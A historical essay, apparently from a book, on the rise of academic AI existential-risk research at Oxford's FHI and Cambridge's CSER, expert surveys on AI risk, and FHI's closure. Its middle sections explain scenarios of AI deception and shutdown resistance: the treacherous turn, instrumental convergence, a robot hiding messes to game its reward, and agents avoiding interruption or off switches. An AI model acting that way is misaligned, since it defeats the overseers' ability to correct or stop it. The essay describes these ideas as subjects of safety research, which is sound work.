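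The response to the essay was some evidence for his second step. A commenter on Coyne's blog wrote "Shame about Huw Price" and added that his work on the philosophy of time was good. Coyne treated it as suspicious that the Templeton World Charity Foundation had supported the essay and that Rees had won the Templeton Prize in 2011. The founders had hoped that Cambridge's reputation would help their subject, so they had little ground to object to being judged by their funder's.

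### Oxford and Cambridge compared

CSER and FHI shared a central concept and, for a while, a member of staff, but they had different beginnings.

| | FHI, Oxford | CSER, Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Nick Bostrom, who had also co-founded the World Transhumanist Association | Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn |
| First money | Part of James Martin's gift to the university | A donation from Tallinn |
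| Early topics | Human enhancement, reasoning, catastrophic risk and later AI | Engineered disease, AI, climate change, loss of species and nuclear war |
| First home | Faculty of Philosophy | A centre for the arts, social sciences and humanities |

Neither Price nor Rees came from the transhumanist movement, and CSER did not study how to improve human beings. Its founders disagreed about which danger was worst. Tallinn worried mainly about AI and Rees about biotechnology. A Cambridge zoologist told Price that designer bacteria were the real threat and that AI was comparatively far-fetched. The centre could be useful to all of them, so its existence did not mean that Cambridge had endorsed the argument about AI.

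In an interview with the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Ó hÉigeartaigh defined an existential risk as one that might wipe out humanity or "permanently and drastically reduce our potential for future flourishing". The wording is very close to Bostrom's in 2002, but where Bostrom had described a world government that prevents people from becoming posthuman, Ó hÉigeartaigh described a nuclear war whose survivors would struggle to rebuild civilisation. Almost anyone would call such a war a disaster, whatever they think of transhumanism.

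He said that existing AI was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but that this might be very different in 20 to 50 years. He disliked comparisons with the Terminator films because they focused people's attention on a few unlikely scenarios.

He also mentioned that CSER had invited the biologist Paul Ehrlich to lecture on the loss of species. Ehrlich was one of the famine forecasters whose mistakes had taught the Extropians to distrust predictions of catastrophe. At CSER, he compared losing species to taking rivets out of an aeroplane one at a time.

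However, the Oxford and Cambridge institutes drew on the same network of people. Tallinn had brought his fears about AI from the circle around Yudkowsky, Ó hÉigeartaigh came from FHI, and Bostrom advised CSER's main project. Someone who heard in 2014 that both universities had institutes worried about AI might have wrongly thought that they had reached the same conclusion separately. CSER did allow dissent, and one of its researchers, Luke Kemp, later co-wrote a well-known criticism of the field.

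### CSER in 2026

CSER has outlived FHI, which closed in 2024, and is now part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity. In its submission to REF 2021, the university credited CSER with creating a parliamentary group on future generations and with changing international norms on the publication of AI research. Universities write these submissions to make the case for their influence, so they are better evidence of what CSER attempted than of how much it achieved.

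CSER's funding long remained precarious. According to *University of Cambridge*, the Future of Life Institute's record of a $1 million grant, CSER could not have recruited its next director without the institute's support. The grant helped pay for a five-year post, which the historian Matthew Connelly took up in July 2023. Sonja Amadae, a political scientist from Helsinki, succeeded him in March 2025. Amadae works on nuclear war, climate change and how AI affects people's ability to manage catastrophic risks (University of Cambridge, *Sonja Amadae*).

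The centre now does much of what an ordinary academic department does. It helps teach a master's degree in Global Risk and Resilience, and in 2026 Cambridge advertised for another assistant professor at the centre. The university's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines* reports that CSER has launched a free online textbook and course on nuclear weapons. AI is one of several subjects its staff study.

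CSER's reputation has also brought it money. Carl Feinberg, a software entrepreneur with a passion for physics, got to know CSER through his friendship with Rees and has given several million dollars to endow a Rees Feinberg Professorship of Global Risk. In the University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation*, Rees welcomes the gift as "a step towards establishing CSER as a permanent feature of the University".

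## 2011 to 2017: computer scientists join, and argue over who is an expert

In January 2011 Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) held its first conference on AI, the Winter Intelligence Conference. Speakers included Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded DeepMind, a London company that aimed to build machines with general intelligence. The institute also circulated an early manuscript of Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence, so some people who hoped to build such machines could read about his worries more than three years before the book was published.

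In December 2012 FHI hosted the annual conference on "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, a label used by a small group of researchers who thought mainstream AI focused too much on narrow tasks. FHI then held its own conference on the impacts and risks of AGI. Only seven of the 111 participants came just to discuss the impacts, so most of them wanted to build AGI. In September 2013 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the keynote at a third Oxford conference, on the philosophy and theory of AI. Sandberg gives much of the credit for these meetings to Vincent Müller, a philosopher who had joined FHI through another project on future technology.

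Unlike earlier speakers, Russell had co-written the textbook from which most students learned AI, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig of Google. Its third edition had already cited Yudkowsky on the risks. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky had looked for supporters of the argument with proven skill in building or understanding technology, and had found few. Hassabis and Russell clearly had that skill. Speaking at the conference did not commit Russell to the host's opinions, but he soon began to argue the case himself.

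### *Superintelligence*

While Bostrom expanded his chapter on AI into a book, a study group at FHI discussed the drafts and turned some of the questions into separate papers. The institute also hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. Oxford University Press, which is part of the university where Bostrom worked, published *Superintelligence* in 2014, so the book carried Oxford's name for both its author and its publisher.

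The main argument runs as follows:

1. People will probably build a machine of roughly human intelligence at some point, whether by writing better software, copying a brain or some other route.
2. The machine may then improve quickly, because it can do research on its own design.
3. Whoever controls the first such machine, or the machine itself, may gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world.
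4. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis.
5. Very different final goals lead to similar intermediate ones. A machine cannot make paperclips or prove theorems if someone switches it off, so either goal gives it a reason to prevent that. The usual name for this is instrumental convergence.
6. A machine that understood its situation would cooperate while it was weak and stop once it was strong enough to resist. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. It makes good behaviour during testing weak evidence of safety.
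7. People therefore need to know how to control such a machine before they build it.

For the second step Bostrom gives a simple formula:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the machine, and recalcitrance is how hard the machine is to improve. The effort grows slowly while people do the work, but once the machine does most of it, the effort grows with the machine's intelligence. If each improvement is no harder than the last, intelligence then grows exponentially. If the difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel out and intelligence grows linearly. The formula doesn't determine which case is realistic. Hanson, who had doubted since 1998 that one AI would suddenly pull far ahead of the rest, could accept the formula and still expect slow growth.

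A philosopher is well placed to defend steps four and five, which are mostly about how goals and reasoning relate. But the fourth step is only about which kinds of mind are possible, not which kinds engineers are likely to produce, and a machine that learned from human writing might pick up some human values. The second and third steps are about engineering and economics, in which Bostrom had no special standing.

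Famous businessmen recommended Bostrom's book anyway. In August 2014 Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, called it worth reading and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In January 2015 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said he was concerned about superintelligence and did not understand why some people weren't. The next month Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and called the book the best thing he had seen on the subject.

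Gates knew a great deal about software, but none of the three had done research on AI. Their praise is good evidence that the argument persuaded powerful people, but much weaker evidence that it is sound. The argument didn't persuade Musk and Altman to keep away from the technology, and in December 2015 they helped to found OpenAI, which set out to build general AI.

### From extinction to "robust and beneficial" AI

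In May 2014, two months before the book appeared, the *Independent*, a British newspaper, published an article by Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that success in creating AI "would be the biggest event in human history" and might also be the last. They complained that hardly anyone did serious research on the problem outside a few non-profit institutes, such as FHI, its Cambridge counterpart CSER, Yudkowsky's MIRI and the new Future of Life Institute. Headlines mostly credited the warning to Hawking, although Russell was the only AI researcher among the four.

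Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and three others had founded the Future of Life Institute in the Boston area that spring. In January 2015 it brought several dozen people to Puerto Rico for a meeting closed to reporters, where university and company researchers met staff from institutes such as FHI. Afterwards it published an open letter that called for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" and included the words "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

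The letter mentioned the possible end of disease and poverty, and "potential pitfalls", but not extinction. An accompanying paper by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark listed topics for research, including unemployment, the law on driverless cars, and autonomous weapons. It divided the technical work into four questions:

- **Verification:** did we build the system correctly?
- **Validity:** did we build the right system, or does it meet its specification and still do harm?
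- **Security:** can outsiders tamper with it?
- **Control:** if we got it wrong, can we still correct it?

Someone who wrote braking software could work on all four without thinking about superintelligence. The paper also discussed long-term dangers, including an intelligence explosion, but as one topic among many. Thousands of people signed the letter, including Hassabis, Norvig and the three best-known researchers on neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

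LeCun and Bengio were two of the most eminent signatories, but signing in 2015 did not mean that they feared extinction or endorsed Bostrom's argument. In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, LeCun stresses how hard it would be to build human-level AI. Bengio told the magazine that people in his field worried instead about "the fear-mongering that is happening", which could put off investors and students or lead "crazy people" to attack researchers. Bengio changed his mind years later.

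The new wording was partly tactful, but it also described a problem engineers could work on. An advocate of safety research told Vice that a crash is annoying on a laptop but would be far worse in an AI system that controlled a nuclear arsenal. In this comparison, the danger is a more serious version of a familiar fault, so programmers can start by studying the familiar one.

Within days of the letter, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research. Almost 300 teams applied, and 37 shared about $7 million in the first round. FHI's researchers received $1.8 million of that, roughly a quarter. The money supported computer scientists in ordinary university departments as well as people who had been warning about AI risk for years.

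The paper that did most to establish the technical subject was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published in June 2016. Most of them worked at Google or OpenAI. One, Paul Christiano, had earlier worked on logic problems at a MIRI workshop. They defined accidents as harmful behaviour that nobody intended, and explained five kinds with the example of a cleaning robot:

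- It knocks over a vase because its instructions only mention cleaning.
- It covers up a mess because its reward depends on seeing none.
- It cannot ask a person about every object, so it has to learn from occasional advice what it may throw away.
- It tries out a new mopping technique on an electrical socket.
- It learned its job in an office and behaves dangerously in a factory.

They mentioned fears about superintelligence but thought it more productive to discuss accidents in terms of existing methods. The second example is recognisably Bostrom's problem of a machine that does what it was told in a way nobody wanted. With the robot, however, researchers could build the system, measure how often this happened and publish the result.

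FHI adapted too. Sandberg recalls that AI practitioners doubted there was any real science in AI safety, so FHI began to publish at their conferences. In 2016 Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind studied machines that learn by trial and error from rewards. If people often interrupt such a machine, it may learn to avoid the interruptions because they reduce its reward. Armstrong and Orseau proved that one standard learning method does not have this flaw and that a small change removes it from another. Their proof covered simple learners and did not establish whether a more capable system would figure out the arrangement.

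In August 2016 Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, with $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy, the funder Karnofsky ran. One of his group's early papers, *The Off-Switch Game*, shows how far the subject had moved. I. J. Good had speculated in 1970 about how a machine might stop people from cutting its power. Russell's group turned the problem into a calculation. Suppose a robot is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to its owner, and only the owner knows which. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the owner decide:

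- Acting at once is worth (10 − 8) ÷ 2 = 1 on average.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth (10 + 0) ÷ 2 = 5, because the owner allows the good action and stops the bad one.

A robot that is unsure what its owner wants therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch. That reason disappears if the robot becomes certain, and it weakens if the owner often makes mistakes. The result also assumes the robot is trying to give its owner what the owner wants, which nobody yet knew how to guarantee.

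### Asking the experts

Supporters of the argument also tried to find out what AI researchers thought of it. In the early 1970s the British AI pioneer Donald Michie had already polled 67 computer scientists who worked in or near the field. About half of those who answered a question on the risk that machines would take over human affairs called it "negligible", and most of the rest called it "substantial". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) records Michie's poll and reports on the survey the two men ran in 2012 and 2013.

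Müller and Bostrom avoided terms such as "singularity" that might put people off. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they thought there was a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of such a machine existing. They also assigned probabilities adding up to 100 percent to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

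| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of such a machine | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Participants in the 2012 AGI conferences in Oxford | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
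| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

Two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences organised by Müller or FHI, and those people were much more worried than the other two groups. The overall figure of 18 percent therefore depends heavily on whom the surveyors invited. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) reviewed the early surveys and trusted only the most-cited group of 29 people.

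Sceptics may also have been less willing to answer. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s and had been a keynote speaker at Müller's 2011 conference, refused to complete "such a biased questionnaire". Because of this concern, Müller and Bostrom wrote personally to 28 people who had not replied, but only three answered. Those three did not give unusually late dates for human-level machines, but three answers are too few to show whether the majority who did not reply were more sceptical.

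Others repeated the results with fewer qualifications. Sophos' *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an existential threat* (2015) seems to have turned an average probability into a share of people. An average of 18 percent could mean that about a fifth of the respondents were certain of catastrophe, or that all of them thought it fairly unlikely. Müller and Bostrom warned readers to take their figures with "some grains of salt". But they also concluded that "the experts" thought superintelligence quite possibly bad for humanity, and that this was reason enough for research.

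Salvador Pueyo, an ecologist at the University of Barcelona, had no connection with the movement. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018), he admits that the idea of AI vastly outperforming people might seem fanciful, but justifies discussing it by citing "recognized scholars", the new institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, and the survey's overall dates. The field's academic standing gave him a reason to consider its argument, though he disagreed with much of it. He criticises the field for treating superintelligence as a technical problem and ignoring the economic system that would produce it.

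### Trespassers, and overpopulation on Mars

Many AI researchers thought that the people making these warnings knew too little about AI. Rodney Brooks, who had directed MIT's AI laboratory, said in 2017 that Hawking, Martin Rees and others who called AI an existential threat did not work in AI themselves. He thought outsiders underestimated how hard it is to make a robot do anything reliably. Philosophers use the term "epistemic trespassing" for passing judgment on a field in which one lacks expertise.

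Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who was then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, made the best-known comparison in March 2015. He said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody has landed on Mars yet, so nobody knows what a crowded colony would need, and anyone who studied the problem now would probably waste the effort. Ng was arguing that the work was premature and unlikely to help, and he could still accept that superintelligence would be dangerous if it ever came.

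Russell answered Ng in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), a chapter of which *IEEE Spectrum* adapted as *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they arrived. AI companies were spending billions of dollars on advancing AI, so it was reasonable to ask what would happen if they succeeded. Russell's comparison is fairer to what the companies said they were doing. Ng's was a reasonable guess about how much anyone could usefully do in 2015, although the results on interruptible machines and off switches came only a year later. In 2023 Ng still did not see how AI would cause extinction, but he arranged to talk to people who did, partly because he highly respected some of them.

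Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to settle the matter with a better sample. In March 2016 the main professional association for AI researchers, the AAAI, sent a question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, people it had honoured for long and important contributions. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty people replied, a response rate of 41 percent:

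| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni added the last two figures together and reported in *MIT Technology Review* that 92.5 percent of the respondents thought superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The headline said the experts did not think superintelligence was a threat to humanity. He also printed some of the respondents' comments. In one, as BioEdge quotes it, a respondent called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" whose institute existed to find existential threats.

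Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not asked anyone whether AI was a threat. Russell himself had taken part in the poll and answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's evidence against worrying included the answer of one of the most prominent people who were worried. The results also agreed with those of Bostrom's survey, in which the most-cited researchers had given an even chance of merely human-level AI by 2050. Bostrom had also written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close. Dafoe and Russell argued that if a danger more than 25 years away were not worth discussing, people should ignore much of climate change too.

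They were right about what the poll could show, but less careful with their own figures. They reported that more than half of the most-cited respondents saw at least a 15 percent chance of a bad outcome. This combined "on balance bad" with "existential catastrophe", so it would have counted a researcher who expected mass unemployment. The same group gave existential catastrophe only an 8 percent chance on average.

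They also recalled that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than a day later. Rutherford's mistake shows that even the best expert in a field can be wrong about what is possible. It doesn't show how often that happens, because people remember the striking failures and forget the times the expert was right.

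The magazine described Dafoe as an assistant professor at Yale and Russell as a professor at Berkeley. In its notice of the article, the Future of Humanity Institute called Dafoe an FHI research associate. He was therefore defending the director of his own institute, while readers of the magazine would have thought that both defenders were independent of it. The connection matters to a reader who was counting how many universities were on each side, but it does not affect the criticism of Etzioni's poll, which anyone can check against the question he asked.

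Etzioni responded in November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that scientists should base claims about AI risk on data, but did not withdraw his conclusion.

### Larger surveys and the effect of wording

The best-known surveys since then come from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group led by Katja Grace. In 2016 she, Dafoe and others wrote to everyone who had published at the two main machine-learning conferences the year before. Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with Yudkowsky's readers, reported that 352 of 1,634 people replied. It welcomed a survey that did not rely on "weird futurist conferences". The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction.

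Grace repeated the survey in 2022 and, on a larger scale, in October 2023, when 2,778 of the roughly 20,000 people invited took part. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent, the same as in both earlier surveys. However, the share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49 percent in the first survey to 70 percent in the third.

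The answers depended heavily on how Grace's team asked the questions. Half the respondents named the year by which something would have a given chance of happening, and the other half gave the chance that it would happen by a given year. The first group expected a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task within 17 years, and the second within 34 years. The combined estimate was 2047. When the team asked about every occupation instead of every task, the estimate was 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

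The questions on extinction have a similar problem. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that advances in AI would cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A different random group, asked about the same outcome as a result of people failing to control AI, gave a median of 10 percent. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Mentioning a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates gave risk estimates nearly a million times lower when the question included the odds of other rare events.

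Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined his invitation because he thought the questions promoted the idea that AI is an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics did the same, the results would be too gloomy. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that the team paid people to take part, and that 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. Her most persuasive point is that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought before also had a median of 5 percent. Worried activists can hardly have produced that figure, but people who have barely considered a question may choose 5 percent simply because it sounds small.

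Selection bias can be very large when nobody tries to limit it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a Harvard audience that answered nearly the same question before a discussion of the subject. The audience's median answer was about 50 percent, ten times the researchers' figure.

A team at University College London thought it was a mistake to ask researchers for probabilities, because doing so treats them as prophets and hides their uncertainty. In the summer of 2024 it emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent of respondents named existential risk, while 11 percent named malicious use, 9 percent misinformation, and 4 percent keeping AI under control or in line with human values (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). The team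 analysed 4,260 responses, from about 4 percent of the people it contacted, so sceptics or worriers could easily be over-represented.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Question about danger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | Chance of an existential catastrophe | Average 18% (8% among the most-cited) |
| Grace and others, 2016 | 352 | 22% | Chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | Median 5% |
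| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 | 41% | None | – |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Same as in 2016 | Median 5%, average 9% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 | 4% | Greatest single worry | 3% named existential risk |

The last two results are compatible, because a researcher who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction and a near certainty of more misinformation could reasonably name either as the greater worry, since misinformation is more likely and extinction would be much worse. O'Donovan and colleagues have good evidence that extinction is not what most AI researchers think about first. They go too far when they call this a corrective to work on long-term risk, since a danger can deserve attention without being most people's chief concern. Karanam, who classified most of the answers, notes that the 3 percent figure was the same in universities and industry, and concludes that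 the language of existential risk has spread from a Silicon Valley niche into the mainstream.

Recent surveys also show how uncertain researchers are about what AI will be able to do. In a 2025 panel described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040 at 81 percent, and another quarter put it at 30 percent.

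Successful forecasters disagree with the specialists too. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which 88 "superforecasters", chosen for their past success with short-range questions, put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while AI experts put it at 3 percent. Although the superforecasters had the better record and the AI experts knew more about the technology, neither group had ever made a prediction of this kind that others could check.

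In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people, mostly academic researchers in machine learning, and found that 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The least worried respondents knew the least about such ideas, while the safety researchers knew somewhat less about ordinary machine learning than their colleagues. Field infers that better explanations would make more experts concerned. That may be true, but people who think a subject worthless rarely learn its vocabulary, so the scepticism may have come first. His response rate was only 10 percent, and most of his safety researchers came from a fellowship programme he belonged to.

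About 77 percent of his respondents also agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, and headlines on either side of the debate could cite someone who holds both.

Some worried researchers go further than Field and treat doubt about AI risk as a fault to be corrected. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, compares it with other kinds of scientific scepticism, lists "denialism" among his keywords and proposes ways to reduce it among AI researchers. The comparison assumes that the science of AI risk is settled. Climate scientists can point to a century of measurements that their critics have to explain, but people who fear superintelligence have no measurements of one.

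The choice of experts has widened. In June 2026 the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* reported on 272 specialists in AI risk from companies, universities, governments and community groups, who judged AI a severe threat to national security and the financial sector. The Queensland researchers looked for people who study AI's dangers, whereas Etzioni had looked for people with long careers in building it. People who study the dangers know the arguments better, but few of them would have chosen the work if they had thought the dangers small.

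## 2017 to 2024: the Oxford institute grows, quarrels with its faculty and closes

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) raised about £4.4 million in its first eleven years. Open Philanthropy then gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Sandberg reports that the donation behind the 2018 grant was then the Faculty of Philosophy's largest ever. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky ran, distributed money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, in ways that effective altruists favoured.

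The grants came with few conditions, so FHI's staff no longer had to study insurance or human enhancement to fund the institute. Like James Martin's gift, they came from a donor who already shared the institute's aims. FHI also won €2 million in open competition from the European Research Council for a project on how to make decisions when the risks are deeply uncertain.

By this time Bostrom's colleagues had concluded that solving the technical problem of AI safety might not be enough, because companies and governments would still have to use the solution. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had described a simple model of why they might not use it. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. More teams or more hostility between them can raise the danger. More surprisingly, knowing how far the others have got can also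 raise it, since a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to skip precautions.

Allan Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to set up its Governance of AI Program, which studied such problems and became the institute's largest team. Another team worked on engineered diseases. In 2018 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, started the Research Scholars Programme, which gave promising young researchers two years at the institute to find their own questions. FHI also began to fund doctoral students elsewhere in Oxford, in subjects from law to zoology. Just before the pandemic it had about 40 staff, ten times as many as in its early years, and put desks wherever they would fit.

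### *The Precipice* and its readers in government

In March 2020 Toby Ord published *The Precipice*, in which he explained existential risk to general readers. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in six. He thought the largest single risk, about one in ten, came from AI that does not share human values. He put the risk from all natural disasters together at one in 10,000.

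The low figure for natural disasters has solid support from an argument Ord had developed with Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Michael Bonsall. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction were 1 percent a century, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. The true risk must therefore be much lower. Nobody can do the same calculation for AI, because people have lived alongside it for less than a century, and for most of that time it could do very little. Ord's figure of one in ten for AI was a personal judgement, though he printed it in the same table as the figure for asteroids.

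Politicians took up the book quickly. Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, quoted Ord in his 2021 address to the UN General Assembly. The speech was mostly about climate change, so Ord's way of describing humanity's situation had spread further than his worry about AI. Ord also advised the UN Secretary-General's office and contributed to the UN's 2020 *Human Development Report*. By the time FHI closed, eight of its members had spoken to the British parliament, and several junior researchers had worked temporarily in government.

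FHI now clearly had access to decision-makers, one of the conditions under which experts persuade governments. The pandemic helped. FHI's biosafety team had noticed the outbreak early in 2020 and warned colleagues to prepare to work from home. Its researchers then set up a forecasting service that reached 10,000 users a day and advised officials from several governments. This work was a good reason to trust them about epidemics, but it was little help in judging whether Bostrom was right about AI.

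### Two ways of judging research

FHI's relations with its faculty worsened as its influence elsewhere grew. Niel Bowerman, the institute's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, explained the tension by telling Ough that the faculty's "currency" was peer-reviewed papers that appear in prestigious journals and are cited by other scholars, whereas FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world".

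Peer review lets philosophers with very different views agree on who has done careful work, and it makes it harder to favour friends. But it rewards contributions to existing debates, and a warning about a new danger may not belong to any of them. FHI's measure, an idea's effect on the world, avoids that problem, but the effect may take decades to appear. In the meantime, the people judging the idea are mostly colleagues who share the author's assumptions.

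The same work could look different by the two measures. A participant in the discussion *FHI has shut down yesterday* sympathised with Oxford, saying the line between inquiry and "activistic 'research'" had become blurred at FHI and citing its proposal for a national institute for biological security. A philosopher could reasonably wonder what such a proposal had to do with philosophy, while FHI would count it a success if a minister acted on it.

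In its early years FHI had to satisfy both standards, as Bostrom and Ord did with the reversal test, which served the institute's purposes and also appeared in *Ethics*. Open Philanthropy's money removed much of the pressure to do this. Bostrom already didn't require staff to teach, and they came under less and less pressure to publish in the usual way. According to Ough's chapter *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), the staff held a brainstorming session in 2019 on what might destroy FHI. The list of suggestions apparently stayed in a private Google document. Many people suggested some kind of administrative trouble. Someone also suggested that too much of the research was ending up in private Google documents, where it could have no wider effect. That suggestion got ten votes, and no other got more than fifteen.

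Some people who knew the institute well doubted its ideas even by its own standard. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, told Ough that a good part of its research was poor and perhaps even harmful to understanding global risk. She thought FHI was wrong to treat AI, disease and climate change as separate hazards instead of studying the institutions that produce all of them. Factory farming, for example, makes new epidemics more likely, and better masks don't change that. FHI usually answered that a small institute was unlikely to change whole industries soon. Seth Baum, who works on catastrophic risk at another organisation, was kinder. He thought the image of a single machine taking over the world was out of date, but that Bostrom had done serious research on such questions while other famous commentators had not.

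### The freeze

Late in 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from hiring staff or raising money. The Faculty sometimes relaxed the hiring freeze after negotiation but never lifted it. The freeze was the immediate danger, because most of the staff had contracts of two or three years and FHI could not replace them when they left. FHI still had much of the £13.3 million, so it could manage for a time without raising more.

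FHI's staff believed that the faculty wanted to stifle them. Sandberg calls the institute's last years a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". His best-known example is a small grant that the funder and the university had both approved. Carrick Flynn, a Yale Law School graduate who had first come to FHI as a volunteer, was the administrator who still had to read and write 308 emails before FHI could spend it. Colleagues began jokingly to call that amount of work "one Oxford". In a discussion of Sandberg's report, Flynn confirmed the number and wrote that "FHI died because Oxford killed it".

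The delays also affected work outside the institute. Jan Kulveit, who had led the epidemic forecasts, wanted to extend them to the whole world to warn of a second wave. A donor offered to pay, but the expansion never happened. Accepting the money proved too difficult, partly because Kulveit needed to hire software engineers from outside the university.

Ough connects the staff's impatience to Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", which argued that a civilisation spread across the galaxies could contain so many happy lives that any delay in reaching it loses an enormous amount of value. On that view, even small administrative delays matter. But the paper mainly concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because extinction would lose all of the future's value and a delay only a tiny fraction. That argument gave FHI good reason to put up with a lot of paperwork if doing so kept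 the institute open.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh thought FHI had brought much of the trouble on itself. He handled its dealings with the faculty for four years from 2011 and later ran Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). He thought the biggest single cause of the closure was probably "garden variety incompetence" by Bostrom in managing the relationship. When Ó hÉigeartaigh arrived, his colleagues regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. He arranged to meet the administrator once a month and found that FHI could do nearly everything it wanted if it followed the right procedure. The administrator later worked on Easter Monday to help with a visa for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

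The faculty's known complaints were mostly small. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email and travelled without filling in risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bill. None of this comes close to justifying closing the institute, but there were many such lapses over the years, and each made work for an administrator who had no share in FHI's fame.

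Ó hÉigeartaigh left FHI's staff well before the freeze, so he is a better witness to how the quarrel began than to whether anyone could have ended it later. He also disliked that the institute praised people for working themselves to exhaustion instead of fixing the cause. Tanya Singh, who ran much of its administration, sometimes worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks. Sandberg accepts part of the criticism, writing that FHI put too little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages.

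### Failed rescues

FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was badly received, which is unsurprising because a donor was asking the head of the university to overrule a faculty.

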